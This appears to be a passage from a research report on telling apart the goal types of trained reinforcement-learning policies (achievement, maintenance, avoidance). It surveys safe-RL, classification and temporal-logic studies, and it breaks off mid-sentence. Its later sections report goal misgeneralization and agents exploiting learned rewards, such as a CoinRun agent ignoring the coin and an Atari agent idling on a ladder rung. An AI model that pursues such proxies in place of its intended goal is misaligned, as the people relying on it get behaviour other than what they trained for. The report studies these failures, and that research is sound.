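Much of safe reinforcement learning lets policies enter a forbidden region as long as they stay within a cost limit. Each step has a reward R and a separate cost C, and the policy should maximize reward while keeping its expected total discounted cost at or below a limit b. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to each step inside a forbidden area and sets b to 5. A run with five steps inside still counts as safe, although □¬q is false of it.

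A common training method subtracts λC from the reward, where λ is the current price of a violation. After each episode, the price changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C_ep − b)),

where C_ep is the episode's total cost and α is a small step size. If the policy spends eight steps inside, the price rises. If it spends two, the price falls, and going in becomes more attractive. The method therefore teaches a policy to ration its entries, and an occasional entry is no evidence that training failed.

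In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) changed both the hazards and the budget after training. In their simplest environment, the policy moves through a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. It can see its own position but not the obstacles or its destination, and it keeps a record of earlier episodes, including their costs. The obstacles were mostly near the centre of the grid during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. The weights stayed fixed, but the cost per episode fell as the policy gained experience of each new grid.

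This is better evidence of avoidance than a fixed detour, because the policy had to use its record of costs to keep off obstacles in new places, though it had to step on some to find them. When Moeini and colleagues gave it a larger budget, it explored more boldly and earned more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. How strongly this policy avoids obstacles thus depends on the budget the experimenter sets, so a test with a single budget could make it look cautious or careless.

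Girstl and colleagues changed the forbidden area for a different kind of policy. Their network keeps its predictions of where the agent will go separate from the weights that estimate the cost of each place. After training with a diamond-shaped forbidden area, they replaced it with a large square, and in another test they swapped the permitted and forbidden areas almost completely. The agent observes only its position, so it could not detect the change until it received new costs. Relearning only the reward and cost weights redirected it around the new areas. They compared paths instead of violation rates because a new layout can make the task easier or harder.

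The swapped layout also shows that ability is hard to control for. The agent had to cross ground it had avoided before, and further training of the whole network sometimes made it worse at this. Girstl and colleagues suspect that the network had no useful representation of places it had hardly visited. Versions that had first seen random observations from the whole grid tended to benefit from the extra training. A policy that avoided a region throughout training may be bad at moving through it, so its failure to enter once the penalty is removed could be due to inexperience.

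### Anti-goals

In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Xu (2026) proposes treating avoidance as its own category in Non-Axiomatic Logic, a system for reasoning from limited evidence. Programmers using this system often express "avoid G" as the goal "not G".

In Xu's example, pressing a button is followed by no pain 90 per cent of the time overall, but by pain 70 per cent of the time when a light is on. A system with the goal "no pain" reasons backwards from the goal to what usually precedes it, and concludes that it should press the button. It may do so even when the light is on, because the general rule has stronger support.

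If pain is an anti-goal, the system avoids whatever leads to pain, but it has no reason to press the button just because pressing is usually followed by no pain. To press it as a precaution, the system needs evidence that pain follows when it doesn't press and doesn't follow when it does. Xu calls this active prevention, as opposed to passive avoidance, which means not doing something harmful. A small program that used these rules chose the expected action in four simple cases, which shows that the rules work as intended but not that other systems need them.

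A policy trained by reinforcement learning can escape the paradox without anti-goals. If it compares pressing the button with leaving it alone, and nothing painful happens when it leaves it alone, it has no reason to press. Xu points out that such a policy may also choose an action with a negative expected reward because the alternatives are worse, so a negative reward doesn't by itself identify something the policy avoids.

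The distinction between passive avoidance and active prevention is still useful for testing trained policies. Most of the experiments above test whether a policy enters a region, and few test what it does when the region moves towards it. The slowly moving heater in the corridor would test this, since a policy that never steps towards the heater may fail to step away from it. Xu cites an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which people learned to avoid punishment more readily by holding back than by acting. A trained policy could similarly learn to stay out of a region more readily than to move away from an approaching one.

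## When the goal type is known, can behaviour reveal it?

An experimenter who concludes that a trained policy has a maintenance goal usually has nothing to check the conclusion against. One remedy is for a programmer to choose a goal type first, write a reward for it, and train a policy with that reward. An observer who doesn't know the reward then tests the policy and names the goal type. If observers usually name the right type, the tests work. If they don't, the tests may be poor, or the policy may have learned something other than the intended goal.

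### One robot, four kinds of reward

A group of roboticists did something like the first half of this plan with a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. They wanted robots that could pick their own tasks, so they needed reward formulas that would work for any goal of a given type. They wrote one formula each for maintenance, avoidance, achievement and approach goals. An approach goal is to keep getting closer to a state, without having to reach it.

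In the formulas, Sₜ is the robot's state at step t, G is the goal, and d measures distance. A state is a list of nine numbers: the speed of each wheel, the direction the robot faces, and a 1 or 0 from each of six sensors showing whether an obstacle is near. The threshold ρ, which was 0.9, is how close the state must be to G to count as being at the goal. At every step, the robot earns 1 point if the condition in the table is true and loses 1 point if it isn't.

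| Goal type | Condition for earning a point | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | d(Sₜ, G) < ρ | The robot is in the goal state |
| Approach | d(Sₜ, G) < d(Sₜ₋₁, G) and d(Sₜ, G) > ρ | The robot is closer than it was one step ago, but not there yet |
| Avoidance | d(Sₜ, G) > d(Sₜ₋₁, G) and d(Sₜ₋₁, G) > ρ | The robot is farther away than it was one step ago, and was not in the state then |
| Achievement | d(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁, G) < ρ | The robot's state has just changed in the desired way |

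The achievement and avoidance formulas depart from the definitions used so far. The achievement goal is a change, such as both wheels speeding up, rather than a state, and the robot earns a point every time the change occurs. The best policy therefore repeats the change as often as possible, and it would fail any test of whether it stops. Under the avoidance formula, a robot parked at a safe distance loses a point at every step because it is no longer moving away. The roboticists point out that either half of the condition could be used alone, and the second half alone would be close to □¬q.

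The robot learned with Dyna-Q, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The table estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. To limit the size of the table, the program rounded wheel speeds and directions to nine values each. After each real step, it also made 25 practice updates from transitions it had recorded earlier.

The design meets one requirement of a classification test because it used the same 12 states as maintenance, approach and avoidance goals. These included moving forward at high speed in a certain direction and standing still with an obstacle in front. For each state and type, the roboticists ran ten trials of 25,000 steps in a square arena 5 metres wide, and cleared the table between trials. The achievement goals were a separate list of 22 changes.

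They measured performance in seven ways:

- M1 is the number of times the robot stayed in the goal state for at least two steps in a row.
- M2 is the total number of steps on which it earned a point.
- M3 is the average length of a stretch in the goal state.
- M4 is the length of the longest stretch.
- M5 is the percentage of steps on which a robot earned a point for approaching or, if it had an avoidance goal, for moving away.
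- M6 counts the occasions on which it did so for at least two steps in a row, as a percentage of all steps.
- M7 is the number of times a robot failed to avoid the state it was supposed to avoid.

The table gives the range of average scores. Eight of the 12 states occur in open space. The other four involve a nearby obstacle, and the arena's walls were the only obstacles.

| Trained as | Measure | Eight open-space states | Four states near a wall |
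|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | M1 | 37 to 192 | 0 to 1 |
| Maintenance | M2 | 427 to 888 | 0 to 3 |
| Maintenance | M3 | 4 to 14 | 0 to 1 |
| Maintenance | M4 | 36 to 188 | 0 to 5 |
| Approach | M5 | 32.5 to 37.3% | 36.7 to 37.3% |
| Approach | M6 | 7.4 to 8.8% | 8.6 to 8.8% |
| Avoidance | M5 | 32.6 to 37.0% | 34.9 to 35.6% |
| Avoidance | M6 | 7.5 to 8.6% | 8.1 to 8.3% |
| Avoidance | M7 | 6 to 45 | 0 to 1 |

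These scores describe how well the robot did at each task. They don't show that an observer could tell the types apart, because the roboticists scored each robot only on the measures for its own type. M5 and M6 appear under both approach and avoidance, but they count steps towards the state for approach and steps away from it for avoidance. The roboticists also didn't include a robot acting at random for comparison. And the scores were recorded while the robot was still learning and taking some random actions, not in a separate test afterwards.

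If M7 also counts steps, M2 and M7 allow a rough comparison between maintenance and avoidance goals. A robot trained to maintain one of the open-space states spent at least 427 steps in it, while a robot trained to avoid one spent at most 45, so an observer could have separated the two groups by counting steps. Counting would not work for the states near a wall, because the robot was hardly ever in them under either reward.

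Even in open space, it's unclear which robots had learned the most, because it's unclear how well they would have done by chance. The roboticists calculated that if every combination of position, speed and direction were equally likely, the robot would be in a given open-space state 0.13 per cent of the time, or about 33 steps in 25,000. On that basis the avoidance robots, with 6 to 45 steps, had barely improved on chance. But the roboticists counted only one combination of rounded speeds and direction. Neighbouring values are 0.7 apart, within the threshold of 0.9, so several combinations would count as the same state and the true figure could be a few hundred steps. In that case the avoidance robots had learned a lot, and the maintenance robots had improved on chance by less than it seems. A few trials with random actions would have settled which figure was right.

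The approach and avoidance scores are harder still to interpret. A robot can't keep getting closer to a state forever, so it has to move away before it can approach again. A robot drifting aimlessly back and forth might spend a third of its steps getting closer, a third getting farther away and a third at the same distance, which would roughly match both sets of M5 scores. One of the 12 states combines sensor readings that no position in the arena seems to produce, yet its approach score was 36.9 per cent, above the average. The roboticists take this as a sign that the robot can approach a state it can't reach, but it could also mean that the score has little to do with the goal.

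Of the 22 changes used as achievement goals, the robot never made 14, some because they were impossible and others because they were so small that they disappeared when the program rounded the numbers. Six more occurred between 10 and 54 times per trial on average. Only two were frequent. One was raising the speed of both wheels, which the robot did 6,521 times in an average trial by speeding up, reaching the maximum and starting again. The other was "no change", which is effectively a maintenance goal. The robot earned a point for it on all 25,000 steps of every trial, including the first few, before it could have learned anything.

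The roboticists also combined the formulas with if-then rules. In one arena, the robot earned points for turning when there was an obstacle in front or to the side, and for moving forward otherwise. It learned to avoid obstacles, although its reward consisted only of achievement and maintenance formulas. An observer who said that this robot had an avoidance goal would describe its behaviour well, but the label would not match the formulas used to train it.

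### Sorting policies by their origin

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, gave the job of the observer to a program. They were interested in whether a policy pursues goals at all, not in what type they are, but their method is a form of classification with known answers. They produced policies in three ways:

- For a random policy, they picked an action for each state at random.
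- For a dense-reward policy, they gave every state or every move a random reward between −1 and 1, and found a policy that collects nearly as much as possible.
- For a sparse-reward policy, they gave random rewards to only a few states or moves and practically nothing to the rest, and again found a policy that does nearly as well as possible.

They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of these groups. The classifier gives each policy a probability c of belonging to the group that is supposed to be more goal-directed. The policy's score is c / (1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. By Bayes' rule, if the classifier is accurate, a score of 4 means the more goal-directed method is four times as likely as the other to produce that policy.

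In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, random policies stayed in the same state more often than the other policies did, and this was the best clue for telling them apart. The classifiers could not reliably separate sparse-reward policies from dense-reward ones in these worlds.

The classifiers did better at this in Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies with rewards in 1 per cent of the states and 50 with rewards in all of them, using tables of estimates much like the e-puck's. The classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. Xu and Rivera then tested them on policies trained with Taxi's ordinary reward, which is 20 points for delivering the passenger, −10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place, and −1 for any other step. This reward is fairly sparse,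 because only delivery earns points, but the classifiers put the policies firmly in the dense group.

Xu and Rivera suspect that this happened because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once. When rewards are scattered at random over the states, a policy can stay in one rewarded state, or circle through several, and collect points until time runs out. In this report's terms, the ordinary Taxi reward sets an achievement goal, while the random rewards favour something closer to maintenance. The only sparse rewards the classifiers were trained on were the random ones, so they may have learned to recognise policies that settle into a state or loop rather than policies with sparse rewards.

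Two further tests fit this explanation. Xu and Rivera altered some of the ordinary Taxi policies to stay in the same state less often, and the classifiers placed them in the dense group even more confidently. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed, although the policies were much worse at pursuing anything. But Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive, and the results varied with the classifiers' settings.

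If the explanation is right, it is encouraging, because it would mean that a reward available once and a reward available repeatedly leave different traces in a policy, and that a program can detect them. This program could read the policy's chosen action in all 500 states, whereas an ordinary observer would see only the actions in states the taxi visited. But even when the goal types are known, a classifier can get nearly all its training examples right by using a property that merely correlates with the label, and the mistake becomes visible only when somebody tests a policy for which the property and the label don't match.

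### Inferring a formula from runs

Other programs search for a temporal logic formula that describes an agent's behaviour. This seems ideal for finding a goal's type, because ◇p would be an achievement goal and □p a maintenance goal.

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) judge a formula by its violation cost, the number of steps one would have to delete from a run to make the formula true. Later steps count for slightly less. If an agent is away from the lamp for two steps, "always at the lamp" has a violation cost of about 2. The agent should violate a good formula much less than a random agent would. The formula should also be short, since a long enough one can fit almost anything. The search starts with 100 formulas, then recombines and mutates the better ones for 50 generations.

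Kasenberg and Scheutz's first example is an agent that can either try or not try. Trying leads to a good state 1 per cent of the time, and not trying never does. The agent's goal was "always good". In three runs of ten steps, it tried every time and reached the good state once. Kasenberg and Scheutz repeated the search for the goal's formula 20 times. When the program used only the states, it found the right formula in 2 searches and returned "always false", a formula that no run can satisfy, in the other 18. When it also used the agent's actions, it found the right formula in all 20. An agent's attempts can therefore reveal its goal even when it almost completely fails to maintain the state.

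The second example went less well. A cleaning robot had to follow a formula that amounts to "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", while recharging its battery when necessary. None of the searches returned this formula. They all returned two shorter ones, "the room is always clean" and "whatever happens, the room is clean again later". Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that an agent following them would behave in exactly the same way. In the recorded runs, the robot reduced the dirt from five units to one, so the room was never clean and "always clean" was false at every step. That formula scored well only because the robot was making faster progress than a random one.

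This ambiguity is a serious problem for identifying a goal's type. The formula the robot had been given is maintenance up to a point, and the two that replaced it are strict and reactive maintenance. Achievement would fit too, because nothing in this world makes the room dirty again. Once the room is clean it stays clean, so "clean at some point" is true in exactly the same runs as "always clean again later". The search could not have returned the plain achievement formula, because Kasenberg and Scheutz considered only formulas that begin with "always". To separate the types, someone would have to make the room dirty again. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest, as future work, that the observer could change the environment and ask for new runs.

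### Comparing two groups of strategies

Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, look for a formula that separates desirable strategies (policies) from undesirable ones. Their program tries formulas from shortest to longest and calculates how likely each strategy is to satisfy them. It looks for a formula that every desirable strategy is clearly more likely to satisfy than any undesirable one. If no single formula does this, it tries combinations.

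They tested the program on Frozen Lake, a grid of 64 squares with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. For each comparison, they used reinforcement learning to produce ten strategies for one task and ten for another. The table shows three of their comparisons.

| Desirable strategies learned to | Undesirable strategies learned to | Formula that separates them |
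|---|---|---|
| Reach a and never enter a hole | Reach a | Never enters a hole |
| End up staying at a, and never enter a hole | Reach a and never enter a hole | Ends up staying at a, or equally well, keeps returning to a |
| Keep visiting and leaving a, and never enter a hole | End up staying at a, and never enter a hole | Is away from a again and again |

The middle row compares a maintenance goal with an achievement goal, both about the same campsite. The strategies behaved differently, and without any hint about where to look, the program found two formulas that described the difference equally well, "ends up staying" and "keeps returning". A strategy that settles at the campsite for good satisfies both formulas, so comparing it with strategies that satisfy neither can't distinguish them. That requires a strategy that comes and goes, as in the last row.

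These formulas describe how the groups of strategies differ rather than the goals they pursue. In the first row, the formula leaves out the campsite because all the learned strategies reach it. The test also wasn't blind, because the program was given the groupings from the start. Roy and colleagues designed it to return only formulas that fit every example, so a perfect fit doesn't show how accurately a formula would classify new strategies. The program also had each complete strategy and the exact odds of slipping, so it could calculate probabilities that an observer would have to estimate from many runs.

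The number of examples affected the result. In a second set of tests, Roy and colleagues compared good and mediocre strategies for the same task. One task was to keep returning to a and to reach b at least once. With up to 40 strategies, the program returned only "reaches b", and it included the part about returning to a only when there were 50 or more. The shorter formula correctly separated the 40 strategies, but someone who had stopped there would have seen only an achievement goal when the task also involved maintenance.

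### Asking about the runs that matter

A program can save effort by choosing which runs to learn from. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start with ten runs that a teacher has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The program searches all formulas up to a certain size, which can be as many as 5.1 million, and keeps those that agree with the labels. It then picks two of these, works out a run on which they disagree, and asks the teacher to label it. Either label eliminates at least one of the two formulas.

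They tried this on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in simulated environments such as Taxi, and ran five searches for each. When the program compared its best guess with every remaining candidate, it identified the target in all 180 searches. It needed an average of 6.2 further questions when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could ask only about runs that were possible in the environment. The teacher was another program, which knew the target formula and never made a mistake.

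"Identified" here can mean finding either the target formula or a different one that agrees with it on every possible run. In the environments, only 30 of the 80 searches ended with the target itself, and the other 50 ended with one of these equivalents. In Taxi, for example, behaviour can't distinguish "delivers the passenger" from "picks up the passenger and later delivers them", because a taxi must pick up a passenger before delivering them.

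Roy and Huang also tried a faster version that gives up if none of three rivals leads to a useful question. Across several variants, it produced 135 wrong answers in the environments. When they checked each answer against 60 runs of random actions, they caught only 3 of the 135, and with 300 runs they caught only 21. The formulas that escaped detection disagreed with the target on at most 0.2 per cent of random runs. Testing against more ordinary behaviour can therefore keep confirming a wrong description of a goal that a single well-chosen situation would expose.

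Roy and Huang use a version of temporal logic for runs that end, which makes some goal types indistinguishable by definition. "Ends up staying at a" and "keeps returning to a" are both true whenever the agent is at a in the last step. Under this logic, the two formulas that tied on Frozen Lake differ only for a run with no steps.

The teacher could also give a hint about the requirement, such as that it concerns the order of events, and the program would search formulas of that kind first. With wrong hints, the program identified the target in 43 of 80 searches in the environments, down from 80. It failed because it stopped at a formula of the wrong kind that agreed with all the labels. An observer who may answer only "achievement", "maintenance" or "avoidance" could easily make the same mistake with a policy that has none of these goals.

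A trained policy can't act as the teacher, because it produces runs without labelling them. But an experimenter can choose disturbances the way the program chooses questions, much as Amin and Singh chose each new maze to rule out rival rewards.

### A blind classification experiment

None of these researchers trained neural networks with a reward for each type of goal and then asked an observer who didn't know the rewards to classify the networks' goals. The following design would do this.

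A network with memory controls an agent in a room with a platform. The agent starts each episode three steps from the platform, and the episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The agent can walk, stand still, or grip a rail on the platform. About once every fifty steps, a flag goes up, and then a gust of wind blows the agent three steps off the platform unless it is gripping the rail. The agent loses 0.01 points for each step it walks and 0.5 points per gust for gripping the rail. The table shows three rewards and the behaviour that would earn the most under each.

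| Goal type | Reward | If something pushes the agent off | If the flag goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 point for first reaching the platform, nothing afterwards | Stays where it lands | Does nothing |
| Maintenance | −0.1 for every step off the platform | Walks back | Does nothing |
| Avoidance | −0.1 for every step off the platform, and −5 each time it leaves | Walks back | Grips the rail |

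All three goals concern the same platform, so their content doesn't reveal their type. The three agents also behave alike in calm weather, since each walks to the platform and stands still. In wind, the maintenance and avoidance agents should differ. An agent with the maintenance reward loses about 0.33 points if it is blown off and walks back, which is less than the 0.5 it would lose by gripping the rail. An agent with the avoidance reward would lose 5.33 points from the same gust, so it should grip the rail. An agent with the achievement reward loses no points if it is blown off after reaching the platform.

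The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Try the tests on hand-written programs with a declared goal of each type. If the observer can't classify these, the tests need work, and there is no point in going on to networks.
2. Train 30 networks with each reward, using several learning algorithms and network sizes, and keep only networks that come close to the best possible score.
3. Add 30 networks that should fit none of the types, such as untrained networks, networks trained on a constant reward, and networks trained to keep visiting the platform and leaving it.
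4. Have somebody else replace the labels with numbers. The observer can start each network anywhere in the room and disturb it, but can't see its reward, its weights or any record of its training.
5. Change the conditions. The platform should be in a new place, the room should have a new shape, and something other than wind should move the agent, for instance a sliding floor. The flag has to stay, because the networks have no other way to know that a disturbance is coming.
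6. For each network, ask the observer to choose one of the three types or "none of these", and to predict what the network will do in one further situation that nobody has tried yet.

Guessing among the four answers would classify about 30 of the 120 networks correctly. The total could still mislead, because an observer who recognised every achievement network and every control, but could only guess between maintenance and avoidance, would get about 90 right, or 75 per cent. The results should therefore show how often the observer mistook each type for each of the others.

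A second observer should see only recordings made in calm weather. If it does about as well as the first, the networks differ in some incidental way, perhaps in how directly they walk, and the disturbances didn't help the first observer. If the observer is a program that learns from labelled examples, it should be trained on networks from one learning algorithm and tested on networks from another. Otherwise it could succeed by recognising a habit that the algorithm produces, much as the Taxi classifiers seem to have recognised policies that settle down.

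Some disagreements between the observer and the labels will be hard to judge. Suppose a network trained with the maintenance reward grips the rail whenever it sees the flag, even though it loses points by doing so, and the observer classifies its goal as avoidance. This is an error according to the label, but we can use the prediction in step 6 to check. If the observer predicts that the network will also take precautions against a new kind of threat, and it does, then "avoidance" was the better description of what the network learned, even though its reward was meant to teach maintenance.

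## Which learned behaviours fit none of the three types?

Anyone sorting trained policies by goal type needs a "none of these" option. Some of the best-known candidates for it come from experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what earned it rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in 2022, using simple video games. They applied the word "goal" to any optimising behaviour, whether or not it aims at a particular state, so the goals they described need not fit the three categories.

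### Moving right

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin that earns its reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The trained agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The coin may still have had some influence, because these agents missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. However, Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their own CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents go for it much more reliably, and a larger share helped further.

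"Reach the end of the level" and "reach the wall" would both be achievement goals. To test whether either described the agent's behaviour, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, so "move right" is a better description.

This resembles the approach goals that the roboticists gave their e-puck, which earned points for getting closer to a target state. A direction has no target state, however. If x is the agent's distance from its starting point, "move right" is more like an endless list of achievement goals:

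◇(x ≥ 1), ◇(x ≥ 2), ◇(x ≥ 3), …

The agent can complete any item on the list but can never finish the whole list. In an ordinary level, the list ends at the wall, so "move right" and "reach the end" predict the same behaviour unless someone makes the wall permeable.

The agent could also have had no goal, only a habit of pressing right and jumping when something was in the way. A level in which the only way forward first leads left would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that turned back in order to get further right would be pursuing a direction, while one with only the habit would get stuck.

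The agent may dodge enemies only as a means to another goal, so its skill at dodging does not establish an avoidance goal either. Ruling out that explanation would require the same controls as for the delivery robot's detour round the rug.

### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the future reward from each state, and PPO uses these estimates to calculate whether the actor's actions turned out better or worse than expected.

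The critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin, were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stayed there or come back after passing through.

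The two components therefore suggest different types of goal. The critic's estimates favour a place, which an agent could aim to reach (an achievement goal) or stay at (a maintenance goal), while the actor keeps moving in one direction. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic alone would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stop at the wall. The critic also only forecasts reward. Its forecast was reasonable in training, where the coin was always by the wall, but a high forecast for a place doesn't mean that the policy will try to be there. The actor chooses the actions, so the label should be based on its behaviour.

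### Corners and gems

In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

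A corner fits the categories better than a direction does, because the agent can reach a corner. But reaching it doesn't show which type of goal the agent has, just as reaching the lamp in the corridor didn't.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar maze and expressed the unintended goal as a formula to measure how well policies pursued it. The formula gives a reward of 1 for reaching the corner "for the first time", which makes it an achievement goal. Without those words, it would also reward a mouse for staying in the corner or returning to it. The score can't show which goal the policy learned, because a mouse that stays in the corner for the rest of the episode gets the same reward as one that leaves.

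In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment (2022), the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there). This shows that the agent followed colour rather than shape. The result is evidence about the goal's content but reveals little about its type, since the agent goes to an object whether it follows colour or shape.

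### Preferences instead of targets

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied choices like this on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the rest trained on two, one after the other. An agent earned 1 point for touching the right object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

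Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The cross was the most influential shape, so the result may depend on which objects the experimenter uses.

They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score s, much like a chess rating. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The agent chooses A about 73 per cent of the time if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and about 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 higher. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

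A set of scores that only ranks states is hard to sort into the three types because it doesn't specify which states count as success. An agent that usually prefers a red cross to a black ring will sometimes go to the ring even when the cross is available, so "reach the red cross" would describe only the top of its ranking. Agents also continued to favour features of the first object they trained on after the second stage of training stopped rewarding those features.

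The experiment doesn't rule out the three types, because its results record only the first object the agent reached. An agent with ranked preferences might stop there, guard the object, or set off for the other one. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one training run for each sequence of objects, so the rankings may differ in other systems.

### Surplus keys

In Keys and Chests, the third kind of game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its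 own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

"Collect every key in the level" is an achievement goal and would explain most of this behaviour. But an agent with that goal finishes when it picks up the last key, and should then be free to open a chest. The trained agent occasionally tried to collect keys it already had, which suggests that no number of keys is enough. This evidence is weak because the attempts were only occasional, and a network without memory may head for anything that looks like a key.

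A better test would be to start the agent with different numbers of keys in its inventory. If it collects keys as readily when it has ten as when it has none, there is probably no number at which it would stop. If it stops once it has five, it may have the achievement goal of holding five keys. The experimenter would have to hide the inventory display in some of the runs, in case the agent is only pursuing the picture of the keys there.

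*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes two related cases from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function also gave points for being on the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

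Both agents were doing what their reward functions favoured, so these aren't cases of goal misgeneralization. They illustrate how an agent that treats a means as an end can appear to have any of several types of goal, depending on what the game allows. It can stay on a rung, which looks like maintenance, or walk past a window again and again, which satisfies □◇p. But it can pick up each key only once, so it has to look for more.

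### How rare the informative levels can be

Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels helped a lot in CoinRun, but the same share would not have been enough in some other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals called for different behaviour. With standard training, policies in the corner maze and in a version of Keys and Chests kept pursuing the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 per cent. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

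Levels that distinguish the intended goal from another goal can have little effect on training if they are rare. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and these levels make up a share α of all levels. A policy that pursues the other goal optimally then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at a policy with the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε.

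Their remedy uses a second program to look for levels where the policy's score falls furthest below the best possible score, and trains the policy on those levels more often. The most powerful version worked in all three games at every share they tried, down to 0.001 per cent. However, it could calculate the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely possible in practice.

The same arithmetic should apply to goal types. Suppose that in only one training episode in a thousand, a policy is pushed away from the goal after reaching it. The policy loses almost nothing by responding wrongly, so training may not determine whether it returns to the goal. It could then return after some pushes and not after others, and neither "achievement" nor "maintenance" would predict its behaviour well.

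### Are these only quirks of simple networks?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the catastrophic pursuit of a wrong goal, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. It points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

The game-playing networks are simple. They have no memory and could not be told what the coin was for, but even a language model that can explain a mistake may still make it. Arghal and colleagues, whose GPT-OSS-20B agent sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing, also tested it in a grid with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, although without a preference it should have taken each route about half the time.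 It reached the goal square in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully override this. Even if the agent had a goal of collecting keys, the experiment can't show which type of goal it was. The grid contained only one key, so the agent never had to choose between stopping after one and making a detour to collect a second.

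### Is maximising a goal?

A program that pursues an achievement goal can check its success condition in the current state. "Get as many keys as possible" has no such condition, because whether six keys count as success depends on whether the agent could have had a seventh, which it can't tell by counting the keys it holds. "Hold at least six keys" does have a success condition, but an agent that stops at six when more are available is not maximising. An agent with either goal would collect every key in a level with exactly six, but their behaviour could differ if a seventh were added.

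In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. They don't count maximising as a goal "in a narrow sense", because improvement in general, such as increasing reward, specifies no value for the agent to reach and so has no end. On this definition, neither collecting ever more keys nor moving right is a goal.

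In their reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, propose that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. On this view, the three types are three patterns of reward, like those in the blind classification experiment. A reward for each step to the right is a fourth pattern, and just as much a goal as the others.

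Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "goal". The reward hypothesis is about what rewards can express, and a policy trained on a reward may not pursue that reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes the common belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will act to optimise it, and the CoinRun agent is a clear counterexample, because it was rewarded for coins but pursued something else. Someone who accepts the hypothesis therefore still has to find out which reward best describes a trained policy. They can then ask whether that reward ever runs out, which is much like asking which type of goal the policy has.

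Rolf and Asada's own mathematics seems at first to undermine their narrow definition, because they argue that any reward function can be explained by hidden goals. They write the reward for action a in situation c as

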